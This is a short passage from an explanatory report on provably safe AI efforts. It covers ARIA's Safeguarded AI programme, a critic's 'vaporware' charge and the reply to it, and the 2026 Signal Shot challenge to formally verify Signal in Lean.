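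The main publicly funded attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared. In early 2025, according to Ammann, it was funding researchers to develop a language for world models that can express several kinds of uncertainty. Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda "vaporware" at the time and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the proposals were recent and some researchers were deliberately waiting for better AI proof tools.

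Those tools now exist, and some of the proposals' supporters are using them on software first. In *Software Verification in Lean*, Bhargavan (2026) reports that the Beneficial AI Foundation and the developers of Lean announced Signal Shot in April 2026, a challenge to verify Signal that is separate from DeepMind's work. Slides that carry Tegmark's name describe the Foundation's plan to verify the protocols and the code's functions separately, and then connect the two.
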